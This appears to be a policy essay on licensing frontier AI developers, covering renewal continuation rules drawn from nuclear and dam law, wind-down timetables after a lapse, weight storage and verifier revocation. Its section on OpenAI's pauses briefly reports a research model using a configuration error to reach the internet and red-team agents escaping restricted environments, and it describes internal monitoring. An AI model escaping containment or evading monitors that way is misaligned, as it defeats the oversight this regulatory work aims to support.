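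A training license that depends on locks, networks and staff checks has little to do with anyone's message. The First Amendment risk is greater for a deployment license that depends on what the model writes. A test of whether a model gives instructions for making a pathogen examines the content of text, so a court could apply strict scrutiny to a rule based on that test, which would require the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could win even then. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful skills without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. The analogy is stronger for biological weapons than for a model that escapes human control, which some judges may find too speculative.

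The *Freedman* safeguards might not apply if a court found that the license had nothing to do with content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court declined to impose them on a permit system for large events in public parks. The Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and let judges review their decisions, so Mark and Scher go a little too far when they read the case to mean that content-neutral rules need no procedural safeguards. Since nobody can predict how a court would classify a particular AI test, the cautious course is to draft as though the protection were strong, as they recommend.

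For renewals, that means writing the deadline into the statute in days and giving the developer a fast route to court. The burden of proof is more awkward, because safety regulators normally require the applicant to prove its case, while *Freedman* puts that burden on the government. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licenses for sexually oriented businesses, the lead opinion kept the deadline and prompt court review but did not require the city to go to court and justify each refusal. A scheme has a reasonable chance of satisfying either version if the developer supplies the tests and the authority must explain to a judge why they are not good enough.

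A rule that treats the authority's silence as a refusal is harder to defend. Under the strict reading of *Freedman*, an authority that wants to stop the speaker has to act within its deadline, so a refusal by default might fail. Under the lead opinion in *FW/PBS*, the rule might survive if the developer could get a decision from a judge within weeks. The question is more urgent at renewal than on a first application, because the developer already has customers who depend on the model and its old license may run out before the judge decides.

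## When a license expires before the renewal is decided

If a federal AI license reached its end date while the agency was still reviewing its renewal, and the AI statute did not address the point, the license would probably stay in force. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions, a license for a continuing activity does not expire while a "timely and sufficient application" for renewal is waiting for the agency's final decision (5 U.S.C. 558(c)). This rule protects companies from losing their permission because an agency was slow. A drafter who wants a different result has to state it in the AI statute, because later statutes change the Act only if they do so expressly (5 U.S.C. 559).

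The default could matter even if developers didn't need a license. If an independent verification organization's license under the FRONTIER Act had an end date and the Act didn't provide otherwise, the organization could keep working past that date while the Commerce Department considered its renewal.

### What counts as timely, sufficient, continuing and final

The law lets each agency set its own filing deadline, so what counts as "timely" can vary widely. According to eCFR's *Effect of timely renewal application*, the government's online text of 10 CFR 2.109, most holders of nuclear licenses must apply at least 30 days before their licenses expire. Operators of power reactors must apply five years ahead, operators of spent-fuel stores two years ahead, and holders of early site permits 12 months ahead.

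Reactors also had a 30-day deadline until the early 1990s. The NRC recounted the change in a February 2026 decision on the Palisades plant in Michigan. In 1990 it proposed a three-year deadline, having judged that 30 days was too short because the technical review alone would take about two years. In the final rule, the NRC noted that a hearing could add another year or more. It chose five years to match the deadline for operators to submit their decommissioning plans, so part of the lead time has little to do with how long a review takes.

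The NRC kept the five-year deadline when it amended 10 CFR 2.109 in March 2026. Its July 2026 proposal would also keep the deadline, but would remove the rule that bars operators from applying more than 20 years before their license ends. An AI authority should limit how early developers can apply. Otherwise a developer with a one-year license could apply in the first week and secure its continuation, and the test results in the application would be almost a year old by the end date.

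An application is "sufficient" when it is complete enough for the agency to review. PG&E, the utility that owns California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, applied to renew its licenses in November 2023. The NRC staff accepted the application after finding that it contained the information the commission's rules require. They had not yet decided whether the plant could run safely for longer, and could still have recommended refusal. If the standard for sufficiency is too low, a developer can keep its license past the expiry date by filing an empty application, while a vague standard lets an official end a license by finding a defect. An AI statute could avoid both problems by listing the documents that make an application sufficient.

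The Supreme Court has read "continuing" broadly. In *Pan-Atlantic Steamship Corp. v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad* (1957), a shipping company held a temporary permission that another statute limited to 180 days. The company had applied in time for a permanent one, and the Court let the regulator keep the temporary permission in effect until it ruled on that application. A federal aviation rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicability of part*, likewise applies the sentence to temporary authorizations, but still lets the regulator terminate them at any time in accordance with law. Maine's version, the Maine Legislature's *Expiration*, omits the condition and protects any license whose holder has made a timely and sufficient application.

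Selling access to a model is clearly a continuing activity. A single training run has a planned end, as a construction project does, so a developer whose run license expired halfway through would have a weaker claim to continue while its renewal is pending. A one-year license to conduct training runs in general falls somewhere in between. The statute should specify in advance which of these activities count as continuing, because that determines whether a developer may keep a cluster of 100,000 chips running after its license expires.

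The last condition concerns when an application is "finally determined". The federal provision refers to a decision by the agency, so it does not protect a developer that loses before the agency and then goes to court. By contrast, the 1961 Model State Administrative Procedure Act, which many states copied, keeps a license in effect after a refusal until the last day for seeking review, or until a later date that the reviewing court sets. The Communications Act also keeps a broadcast license in effect during a judicial hearing. A similar extension is essential if the AI statute treats the authority's missed deadline as a refusal. Without one, the missed deadline would count as the authority's final decision, and the license would end on the day the developer could first sue.

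### Five years past the end date at Indian Point

Indian Point, a nuclear plant on the Hudson River north of New York City, became the best-known case of continuation. Its owner, Entergy, applied in April 2007 to operate Units 2 and 3 for 20 more years. New York State and environmental groups opposed the renewal, and the NRC had not decided by September 28, 2013, when Unit 2's license was due to end. A month earlier, the Associated Press' *NRC Okays Indian Point Two's Operation With Expired License* (2013) had reported that the review could take more than another year. The NRC (2018) renewed both licenses on September 17, 2018, nearly five years after Unit 2's license was due to end.

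Some of the delay had nothing to do with Entergy. Between 2012 and 2014, the NRC issued no final reactor licenses or renewals because a court had rejected its environmental findings on spent fuel and it had to redo them. A rule requiring every plant to shut down when its license expired would have punished operators for a defect in the regulator's work. This is the strongest argument for letting operators continue while a renewal is pending, and it would apply equally to an AI authority delayed by a court ruling or a large budget cut.

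Indian Point Unit 2 took on many of the duties of a renewed license in 2013, five years before it received one. The existing regulations and license conditions still applied during the continuation, and Entergy volunteered to add the programs for managing aging equipment that it had promised for the renewed license, Power Magazine reported. The NRC's *Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2* (2013), a letter sent to the plant before the license's end date, listed the steps that Entergy had to complete. The NRC's record of an earlier telephone call describes two of them. Entergy would confirm by the end of August that it had carried out its renewal commitments, and would confirm by September 28 that it had updated the plant's safety report to include the aging programs.

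An AI statute could require every developer whose license continues during the review to meet the standards that will apply to renewed licenses. For example, if the authority has adopted a stricter standard for guarding model weights and will apply it to all renewals, a developer should have to meet it from the date its old license was due to expire. Otherwise the developer would be exempt from the new standard until its application was decided, and the companies furthest from meeting that standard would benefit most from a slow review.

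By the time the license for Unit 2 was renewed in 2018, the reactor had little operating time left. The renewed license ran only to April 2024, because Entergy had agreed with New York in 2017 to close the plant early, and the reactor shut for good in April 2020. It had operated for about six and a half years past its original end date, three-quarters of that time without a renewed license. Reactors change slowly, so a review begun in 2007 was still of some use in 2018, but after a five-year delay an AI authority would be ruling on models that nobody used anymore.

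### Late filings at Diablo Canyon and Palisades

PG&E had planned to close Diablo Canyon when its licenses expired, in November 2024 for Unit 1 and August 2025 for Unit 2, and had withdrawn an earlier renewal application. It had concluded that California would not need the plant's power after those dates, according to a Federal Register notice from the NRC. By the time the state passed a law to keep the plant open, in September 2022, both five-year deadlines had gone by.

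PG&E asked the NRC to resume reviewing the withdrawn application. The commission required a new one, which could not be timely, so the company needed an exemption, as World Nuclear News' *Regulator accepts Diablo Canyon licence renewal application* explains. S&P Global (2023) reported that analysts thought at least one unit would probably have had to shut in November 2024 without the exemption. On March 2, 2023, the commission agreed to treat an application as timely if PG&E filed it by the end of the year and the staff accepted it for review. PG&E filed by the deadline, and the staff accepted the application. Unit 1's license reached its end date in November 2024 while the application was still undecided, and the unit kept running.

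Mothers for Peace's *Organizations Letter to NRC re Diablo Canyon* (2023) had opposed the request. The letter pointed out that an application at the end of 2023 would come only ten months before Unit 1's end date, and that NRC rules gave the public no way to take part in exemption decisions. The NRC (2023) found that the exemption posed no undue safety risk and that keeping the plant open was in the public interest, given the strain on California's electricity grid.

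The reasons for the Palisades exemption of February 2026 were less urgent. Holtec, the plant's owner, was restarting a reactor that had closed in 2022. The reactor's license ends in March 2031, and Holtec argued that preparing a renewal application five years before then would take people away from the restart. The NRC allowed Holtec to file three years before the license ends, which leaves far more than the 12 months the agency schedules for a review. The NRC added that it could still modify, suspend or revoke the license for cause while the application was pending.

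Both exemptions are defensible, and they suggest that the five-year deadline is now longer than a review requires. But it would be dangerous for an AI authority to copy the reasoning used for Diablo Canyon. The plant received its exemption partly because California could not easily do without it. A developer whose model handles hospital records or bank payments could make the same argument, so the deadline would bind only the companies whose models matter least, such as small competitors. An AI statute could let the authority excuse a late application only for causes outside the developer's control, for a fixed number of days, and after hearing public objections.

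### Annual licenses for dams

Hydroelectric dams have their own continuation rule. If a dam's license expires before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has issued a new one, the Federal Power Act requires FERC to give the current operator an annual license on the old terms, and to do so every year until it decides. The Act sets no limit on the number of annual licenses. This avoids leaving a dam with a full reservoir and no operator.

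The city of Tacoma, Washington, received a 50-year license for its Cushman dams in 1924. The license expired in 1974, and FERC did not issue a new one until 1998. For those 24 years the city ran the project on annual licenses that kept the terms from the 1920s, and it had little reason to hurry. The delay harmed the Skokomish Tribe, because the dams diverted most of the water in the North Fork of the Skokomish River away from the tribe's reservation downstream.

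License holders and regulators can also delay a renewal decision on purpose. The license for PacifiCorp's dams on the Klamath River expired in 2006. A new license needed certifications from California and Oregon that the dams met water quality standards, and federal law gives a state one year to act on a request. PacifiCorp and the two states agreed that the company would withdraw and resubmit its request each year to restart the one-year period. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled that this arrangement did not extend the deadline and that the states had given up their right to object. By then PacifiCorp had operated on annual licenses for more than a decade.

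The same court had considered changes to the old terms in *Platte River Whooping Crane Trust v. FERC* (1989). Conservationists wanted FERC to protect whooping crane habitat while two Nebraska projects ran on annual licenses. The court sent the case back for FERC to consider interim protections, but FERC could impose them only to the extent that it had reserved the power to do so in the original licenses. An AI authority should therefore include in each original license the power to change the conditions if the license is continued, because it may be too late to add that power afterward.

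### Four designs for an AI license

An AI statute could adopt the federal default, which in effect keeps the full license in force until the renewal is decided. It could have the license expire automatically on its end date, even if the review is unfinished. It could let the license continue for a limited time, such as 90 days. Or it could split the license, letting the developer keep existing models in service but not begin new training runs.

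| Design | What the developer may do after the end date | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Full continuation | Everything the old license allowed | A developer that expects a refusal |
| Automatic stop | Nothing that needs a license | Rivals, opponents, and officials who want concessions |
| Continuation with a time limit | Everything, until the limit | The developer before the limit; its rivals and opponents after it |
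| Existing deployments only | Keep current models in service, but start no new training runs | Rivals that are still training; a developer that earns enough from its current models |

Full continuation is fair to a developer that has met every deadline, and it protects customers from a sudden loss of service. But a developer with a poor case can profit from every extra month, and it can delay the decision by sending in thousands of pages, asking for a hearing, or answering each question slowly. Opponents who demand a hearing may also prolong the activity they want to stop, as happened at Indian Point.

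An automatic stop at expiry gives developers a good reason to file early and answer questions quickly. It also gives the authority's staff too much power in the final weeks, when they could ask for concessions that the statute does not require and the developer could hardly refuse. A rival could file objections to try to delay the decision past the expiry date. The rule might not even make officials more cautious. If thousands of businesses depend on a model, officials who haven't finished their review may approve the renewal just before the license expires to avoid being responsible for a shutdown.

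A time limit postpones that moment. The extra months may be enough to finish most reviews, and the limit prevents the decades of delay seen with dams. But the statute has to specify what happens when the limit arrives, or the authority will keep granting extensions. Under one workable rule, the license would end at the limit unless a judge extended it after considering who caused the delay. A developer that had answered every question on time would have a much better case for an extension than one that had withheld its test results.

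If an expired license still covers existing deployments but not the training of new models, the developer keeps its revenue and its customers keep their service, while the authority avoids the risk it knows least about, that of a model that doesn't exist yet. Both sides still have a reason to finish the renewal, but the developer is under more pressure because its competitors can keep training. An authority could use this to hold back a company it dislikes, so the arrangement needs a deadline for the decision and a right to go to court, just as an automatic stop does.

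Splitting the license also requires careful definitions. A developer that expects trouble with its renewal could start several runs in the last week of December and claim that they were existing runs. To prevent this, the statute could let a run in progress continue only up to the amount of computation the developer declared before the renewal deadline. Small updates that repair a security flaw should remain lawful, since a ban on all training would leave deployed models less safe. Splitting the license protects nobody if the dispute is about a model already in service, so the authority would then need its separate power to suspend the license.

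For most frontier licenses, it is probably best to let existing deployments continue for a limited time and put new training runs on hold. A developer could ask a judge to lift the hold if the authority had missed its own deadline. Mark and Scher want the law to define the developer's entitlement. Whichever approach the law takes here, that entitlement would be the right to continue on stated terms after applying on time, with no promise of renewal.

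### A calendar for a one-year license

The dates and periods in this example are illustrative. A license runs from January 1 to December 31, and the developer must apply for renewal at least 120 days before it ends, by September 2. The authority has 15 days to check that the application is complete. If something is missing, the developer has 14 days to supply it and keeps its original filing date.

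| Application | What happens | Position on January 1 if the authority has not decided |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, filed September 2 | The authority accepts it by September 17 | The license continues on whatever terms the statute allows |
| Complete, filed September 20 | It arrives 102 days before the end date, 18 days late | The license lapses, unless the authority has excused the delay |
| Incomplete, filed August 30 | The authority returns it on September 14, and the developer completes it on September 28 | The license continues, because the original filing date still counts |

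The authority can still grant the late developer's application in the 102 days that remain, but the developer bears the risk that it won't. That is harsh for an 18-day delay, and a statute could soften it by charging a daily fee for the first two weeks instead. The fee would have to be large, or developers would treat September 16 as the real deadline.

Without the 14-day period, the incomplete application would have a filing date of September 28, only 94 days before the license ends, and the developer would lose its protection over a missing document. The authority's 15-day limit matters just as much. Without it, officials could declare an application insufficient as late as December 20, when the developer would have no time to correct it. The statute should therefore treat an application as complete if the authority says nothing within 15 days. This default is much safer than approval by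 silence because it settles only whether the review can begin.

A 120-day filing deadline also leaves a gap in the evidence. By September 2, the license has been in force for only eight months, so the application cannot cover the last third of the year. The developer should have to report any new incident, modification or test result until the authority decides.

The length of the next license needs a rule too. Suppose the license continues for 180 days, to June 29 in a non-leap year, and the authority then grants a renewal. If the new one-year license starts on the day of the decision, the delay gives the developer an extra half year. If it starts on the old end date, the developer has to apply again by September 2, about two months after the decision. The second rule takes more work, but it removes a reward for slow answers. Entergy followed the second rule in its application for Indian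 Point, asking for 20 years from the original end dates.

### How much risk would justify stopping

Whether a license should continue depends partly on what a stop would cost. Suppose, for illustration only, that stopping a developer costs society $100 million a day, and that the harm people fear from continuing is a catastrophe worth $1 trillion. Let p be the probability that one more day of operation causes the catastrophe. The expected harm of continuing is p × $1 trillion a day, so continuing is worthwhile only if

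p < $100 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a day.

Over a 180-day continuation, a daily probability at that level adds up to 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^180, or about 1.8 percent. A rougher calculation gives the same figure, since stopping for 180 days would cost $18 billion, which is 1.8 percent of $1 trillion.

The limit rises in proportion to the cost of stopping and falls in proportion to the cost of a catastrophe, and both figures are guesses. If stopping cost only $10 million a day, the limit would be 1 in 100,000 a day, or about 0.18 percent over 180 days. If instead the catastrophe cost $100 billion and the cost of stopping stayed at its original value, the limit would be 1 in 1,000 a day, or about 16 percent over 180 days. Nobody can measure the probability that precisely, so the calculation is most useful for making people state their assumptions. An official who supports continuation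 in the original example must believe that the chance of catastrophe over six months is below 1.8 percent.

Each input is also easy to misuse. The probability should include only the risk that stopping would remove. If thieves have already copied the model, ending the license does little to limit what they can do with it. The cost should be society's loss, not the developer's lost sales, since many customers would move to a competing model. A model with no good substitute costs more to stop, so the formula permits more danger from it, and a developer can improve its position by making itself hard to replace. The formula treats a small chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss equal to its expected value. Most people would pay extra to avoid the catastrophe, and so would set the limit lower.

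The same arithmetic helps in choosing between designs. Suppose that pausing new training runs costs $10 million a day and the runs carry a daily risk of 1 in 20,000, while withdrawing the models in service costs $90 million a day and those models carry a daily risk of 1 in a million. The combined risk is about 1 in 19,600, which is below the limit of 1 in 10,000, so an authority that had to treat them alike would let both continue. But the expected harm from the training runs is $50 million a day, five times the cost of pausing them, while the expected harm from the existing models is $1 million a day, far less than the cost of withdrawing them. On these assumptions, an authority that could treat them separately should pause the training runs and leave the models in service.

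## Stopping safely after a license lapses

A license lapses if the developer applies for renewal too late to keep it in force, if the authority refuses the renewal, or if a time-limited continuation runs out. A statute that just banned operation without a license would then immediately make everything the developer does with its models illegal, including guarding the weights and answering queries from a hospital. The drafter has to decide which activities must stop at once and which may continue for a while.

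### What has to stop and what can continue

Training should stop first, because it can be resumed later and no customer loses a service. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are complete copies of a run's state. A developer that halts a run loses the work done since the last checkpoint and has to pay for idle chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million over two weeks, and less if the developer can put them to other lawful use. The ban on training should cover later fine-tuning as well as the main run, except for small security repairs.

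Internal use should stop almost as quickly, since the model behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was running in-house at OpenAI. Internal use for security has to continue, though. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company also expects models to do most of its security work soon. If a lapse ended all internal use, a developer might have to switch off the systems that guard its weights, so the license should list the security tasks that may continue.

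Deciding whether to allow safety research is harder. A developer that wants its license back has to test the model, so a total ban on running it would make a new application impossible. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and research into what a model can do looks much the same whether the developer aims to limit a capability or sell it. The authority could approve a list of experiments in advance, cap the computation they use, and require machines with no route to the internet.

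Public access can end in stages. The developer should accept no new customers after the lapse. Consumers can switch to another product within days and can download their old files after the model stops running. Businesses need longer to rebuild software around a different model. Any sudden stop also harms customers who have done nothing wrong, as the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models did.

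Hospitals and similar customers need the most time. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters can go back to typing them the next day, but one that has reorganized its emergency triage around the model may not have enough nurses on shift to work without it. Service to such customers could continue for up to 90 days, for existing uses only, while they move to another supplier. The exception should not apply if the authority refused renewal because the model is dangerous in that use.

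### What OpenAI's pauses showed

OpenAI has already stopped much of its frontier work twice without a legal order. Right after the July break-in, it halted all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

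When OpenAI announced that pause on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company restarted it on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on September 1. OpenAI had moved its safety and alignment workloads to the more secure environments first, and a lapse rule should set the same priority. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

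A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents attack its defenses. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. The company then repaired the weaknesses. A developer could do the same work during a lapse if the rules allowed approved testing.

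These episodes show that a leading developer can halt its main training work, sort the rest by risk, and restart later. They are weaker evidence about a compulsory stop, because OpenAI chose what to pause and when to resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. A lapse could also last for months, and staff might leave for competitors in that time.

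Outside checks were also limited. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified the fixes. Under a license, an inspector should confirm both the stop and the repairs.

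A regulator also cannot count on developers to pause voluntarily. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### A timetable for the wind-down

The deadlines below are proposals, counted from the moment of lapse. They put first the steps that cost outsiders least.

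| Time limit | Step | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Save and halt all training runs | Head of training |
| 24 hours | End internal use, except for the security tasks listed in the license | Chief technology officer |
| 72 hours | List every copy of the weights, and lock away those that no permitted service needs | Head of security |
| 5 days | Send the authority a signed statement of what has stopped and what is still running | Chief executive |
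| 7 days | End consumer access, leaving people able to download their files | Head of consumer products |
| 14 days | Submit a list of safety experiments, none of which may start before the authority approves it | Head of safety research |
| 30 days | End ordinary business access | Head of business products |
| 90 days | Move hospitals and other essential services to another supplier, then end their access | Continuity officer, reporting weekly to the authority |
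| Until the authority gives written release | Guard the stored weights and records | Head of security |

A day is enough for the first steps. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying behavior. If the system has flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity. Halting a run when a license lapses should be easier, because everyone has known the date for months.

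The license should name each person and a deputy, because a developer in trouble may be losing senior staff. The authority can check the chief executive's signed statement and prosecute if it is false. If the license lapsed only because the developer filed late, the authority should be able to pause the timetable at whatever step the developer has reached, so that hospitals don't lose a working service over an 18-day delay.

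### Permission to keep the weights without running them

An AI statute that licenses only training and deployment leaves a security gap in the last step of that timetable, because the license's security conditions end when it lapses but the developer still holds the weights. If the statute also required a license for possession, the developer would have to delete the weights, its most valuable asset, before the license lapsed or commit a crime by keeping them.

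Nuclear law avoids both outcomes by separating permission to operate from permission to possess. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 50.51 Continuation of license*, the license of a plant that has permanently stopped operating continues past its expiration date, authorizing ownership and possession of the plant, until the commission notifies the holder in writing that the license has ended. During that time, the holder must decommission the plant, keep it and its spent fuel in a safe condition, and obey all other applicable restrictions. CustomsMobile's *§ 53.1405* shows the same arrangement in the commission's newer reactor rules.

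A companion rule, eCFR's *§ 50.82 Termination of license*, sets out the steps for closing a nuclear plant. An operator that decides to close its plant permanently must certify this to the commission within 30 days, and must certify again once it has removed the fuel from the reactor. Once the commission has docketed both certifications, the license no longer allows the operator to run the reactor or put fuel back into it. The operator must file a plan with a schedule and a cost estimate within two years of closure, then wait 90 days before any major dismantling. In the meantime, it may not do anything that would prevent the site from being released for unrestricted use or leave too little money to finish decommissioning. The license ends after a final radiation survey shows that the site is clean enough to release.

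Most of this also applies to model weights. A possession-only license would let the developer keep encrypted copies in storage, under the same security conditions as before, but not load them onto machines that could run them. The signed list of copies would serve the same purpose as the fuel certificate. The developer could not delete weights or logs without consent, because investigators may need them and a later buyer might obtain a license to use the weights. The license would end when the authority confirmed in writing that the developer had destroyed the weights or transferred them to another license holder.

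A bankrupt AI developer might be unable to pay its guards, and its creditors might press for a quick sale of the model weights. Nuclear reactor operators set aside trust funds for decommissioning, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how they can spend the money. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to deposit enough for two years of secure storage when they receive a license. The deposit would be small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

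The analogy with shutting down a nuclear reactor fails in two places. Refueling a reactor is slow and visible, whereas a developer with the decryption keys could have a stored model running again within hours. The authority might therefore require two people to unlock the weights, one of them from outside the company. Also, no instrument can detect a copy of the weights on a forgotten drive the way a radiation survey detects contamination at a site. The authority would have to rely on storage records and a sworn statement, and the developer should have to report any copy found later, even after the license ends.

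### Why nobody can recall released weights

None of these steps works on weights that the developer has already published. A developer can cut off customers who reach a model over the internet, because the model runs on machines the developer controls. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them on a computer with no connection to the developer, copy them to others, and retrain them to remove the safeguards. According to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as the reason for delaying an open model in July 2025, writing that the company would have no way to take the model back after releasing it.

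After a lapse, the developer can still stop hosting the model's files and publishing updates, and the authority can ask large download sites and cloud companies to remove their copies. These steps make the model harder to find for people who don't have it yet, but they don't affect existing private copies.

A legal order also cannot reach everyone who holds a copy of the weights. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. Unless an order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model. A lapse rule should reach as far, or a developer could hand its weights to a sister company on the last day of its license. But neither would bind a stranger who downloaded the weights a year earlier and isn't acting in concert with the developer. A license to publish weights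 is therefore in effect permanent, whatever its end date, and the authority should grant one only if it would accept the model staying in use forever.

### Plans written before anyone needs them

A developer that starts planning on the day of the lapse will miss most of the deadlines in the timetable. Banking regulators learned this in 2008, when Lehman Brothers went bankrupt with little preparation. Congress then required the largest US banks to file resolution plans, or living wills, that show how each could go through bankruptcy quickly without bringing down the financial system. A plan identifies the services that others depend on and the companies and computer systems behind them, and explains how those services would keep running while the rest of the bank closes.

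Banks have to take these plans seriously because regulators can reject them. In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation found that the plans of five of the eight most important US banks were not credible. That December, they barred Wells Fargo from some kinds of expansion until it fixed its plan. An AI authority could likewise refuse a training license to a developer whose wind-down plan was inadequate. It would be making that decision when nobody is under pressure and the developer wants the license.

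Banking also shows that a prepared plan may go unused. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss government arranged its sale to UBS instead of using the resolution plan regulators had prepared. Officials in a crisis will avoid a procedure that nobody has tried. An AI developer should have to rehearse its wind-down once a year by moving a few willing customers to their backup and halting a real training run for an hour.

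The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some of this preparation from companies that offer an AI system to others, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and used computation worth more than $100 million to develop it. Each company would have to maintain the technical means to stop the system from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut it down completely. When writing the rules, the Department of Homeland Security would have to consider both the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

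If the department ordered a company to act, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), tell operators and users how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check by audit, remote data or inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

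These duties would suit a license lapse, but the bill would not apply to one. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a power to slow or shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's text allows an order only after the department determines that a covered incident has occurred. The bill requires shutdown tools only for systems in use, so an unfinished training run could continue. It also sets no fixed deadline for a company to preserve, notify and confirm, requiring only that it do so "as soon as practicable". TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that shutdown orders raise concerns about continuity for business customers. An earlier version of the system could serve as a backup only if it has its own license. If the developer's company-wide license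 has lapsed, the backup has to come from another provider.

### When the verifier loses its license

A developer can do everything right and still fall out of compliance because of another organization's failure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers must retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The July text on the website of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan requires the Under Secretary of Commerce to write rules listing findings that force the revocation of that license, and sets six as a minimum:

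- The plan that the IVO filed to obtain its license is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless the IVO identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the failure is due to the developer not carrying it out.
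- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its own obligations under the Act.

Only the fourth ground has much to do with any developer's conduct, and even then one developer's failure could leave all the IVO's other clients without a verifier. An IVO's methods can become obsolete through no one's fault, and because the field moves so fast, obsolescence may become a common reason for revocation.

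The text gives the developer no grace period. It sets a deadline for retaining a first IVO but none for replacing one, and an "IVO" is by definition a licensed organization. On a strict reading, the developer is in violation from the day its IVO's license is revoked and could owe up to $1 million a day, or $30 million if finding a replacement took 30 days. A developer that let its own annual registration expire would owe only $10,000 a day. A developer could keep training and selling models while it had no IVO.

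An IVO's license could also be revoked while the developer is preparing its response to an assessment. The developer must send that response to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the assessment, and it must include the IVO's opinion on whether the developer's corrective actions are adequate. If the IVO loses its license on day 10, nobody with a license can supply that opinion in time unless a replacement accepts the work at once. It is also unclear from the text whether the IVO's earlier reports still count. The text does protect the IVO from most lawsuits over assessments it made while licensed, so a later revocation doesn't remove that protection.

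The Under Secretary could fill some of these gaps, because the Act allows any other rules "reasonably necessary" to run IVO licensing. But state attorneys general who opt in could sue over the same violations, and a court might hold that a federal rule cannot excuse a duty Congress imposed. Putting the grace period in the statute would be safer.

Private assessors known as notified bodies certify some high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act. If a body's government designation is suspended, restricted or withdrawn, Article 36 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the body to tell the companies it serves within 10 days. The national authority makes sure that someone keeps the body's files, assesses the effect on its certificates, and has the body suspend or withdraw any that it should not have issued.

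After a full withdrawal, the other certificates stay valid for nine months on two conditions. The authority in the company's home country must confirm that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body must accept immediate responsibility in writing and finish its assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. Because that assessment can take longer than nine months, the authority may need to extend the certificates, which it can do by three months at a time, up to 12 months in total.

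Suspending a certification body is gentler, and the certificates it has issued can remain valid if the authority confirms within a month that they carry no risk and sets a timeline for fixing the body's problems. They can also remain valid if the authority confirms that the body will issue no relevant certificates during the suspension and can still look after its existing ones. If the body can't look after them, the company has three months to show that another body has temporarily taken over. A body that plans to leave the business must give a year's notice.

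Article 36 protects companies when their assessor fails, without assuming that the assessor's work was sound. The FRONTIER Act should do the same, but Article 36's periods are too long for frontier AI. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows almost fivefold in nine months. A better rule would require the IVO to tell its clients of the revocation within two days, give each developer 30 days to retain a replacement, and give the replacement 90 days to recheck the last assessment. Earlier reports would stand unless the reason for the revocation cast doubt on them. A misleading plan would do so, but a recent loss of independence might not. If no other IVO could take on more clients, the Under Secretary could extend the 30 days, but only for developers that had promptly asked for a replacement and kept following the old IVO's recommendations.

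## Suspending a license in an emergency

Unlike a lapse, a suspension may come without warning during a license term, because the authority has learned of a new danger, such as a test result showing that a model can help build a weapon. The statute has to let the authority act within hours and still protect the developer if the authority is wrong.

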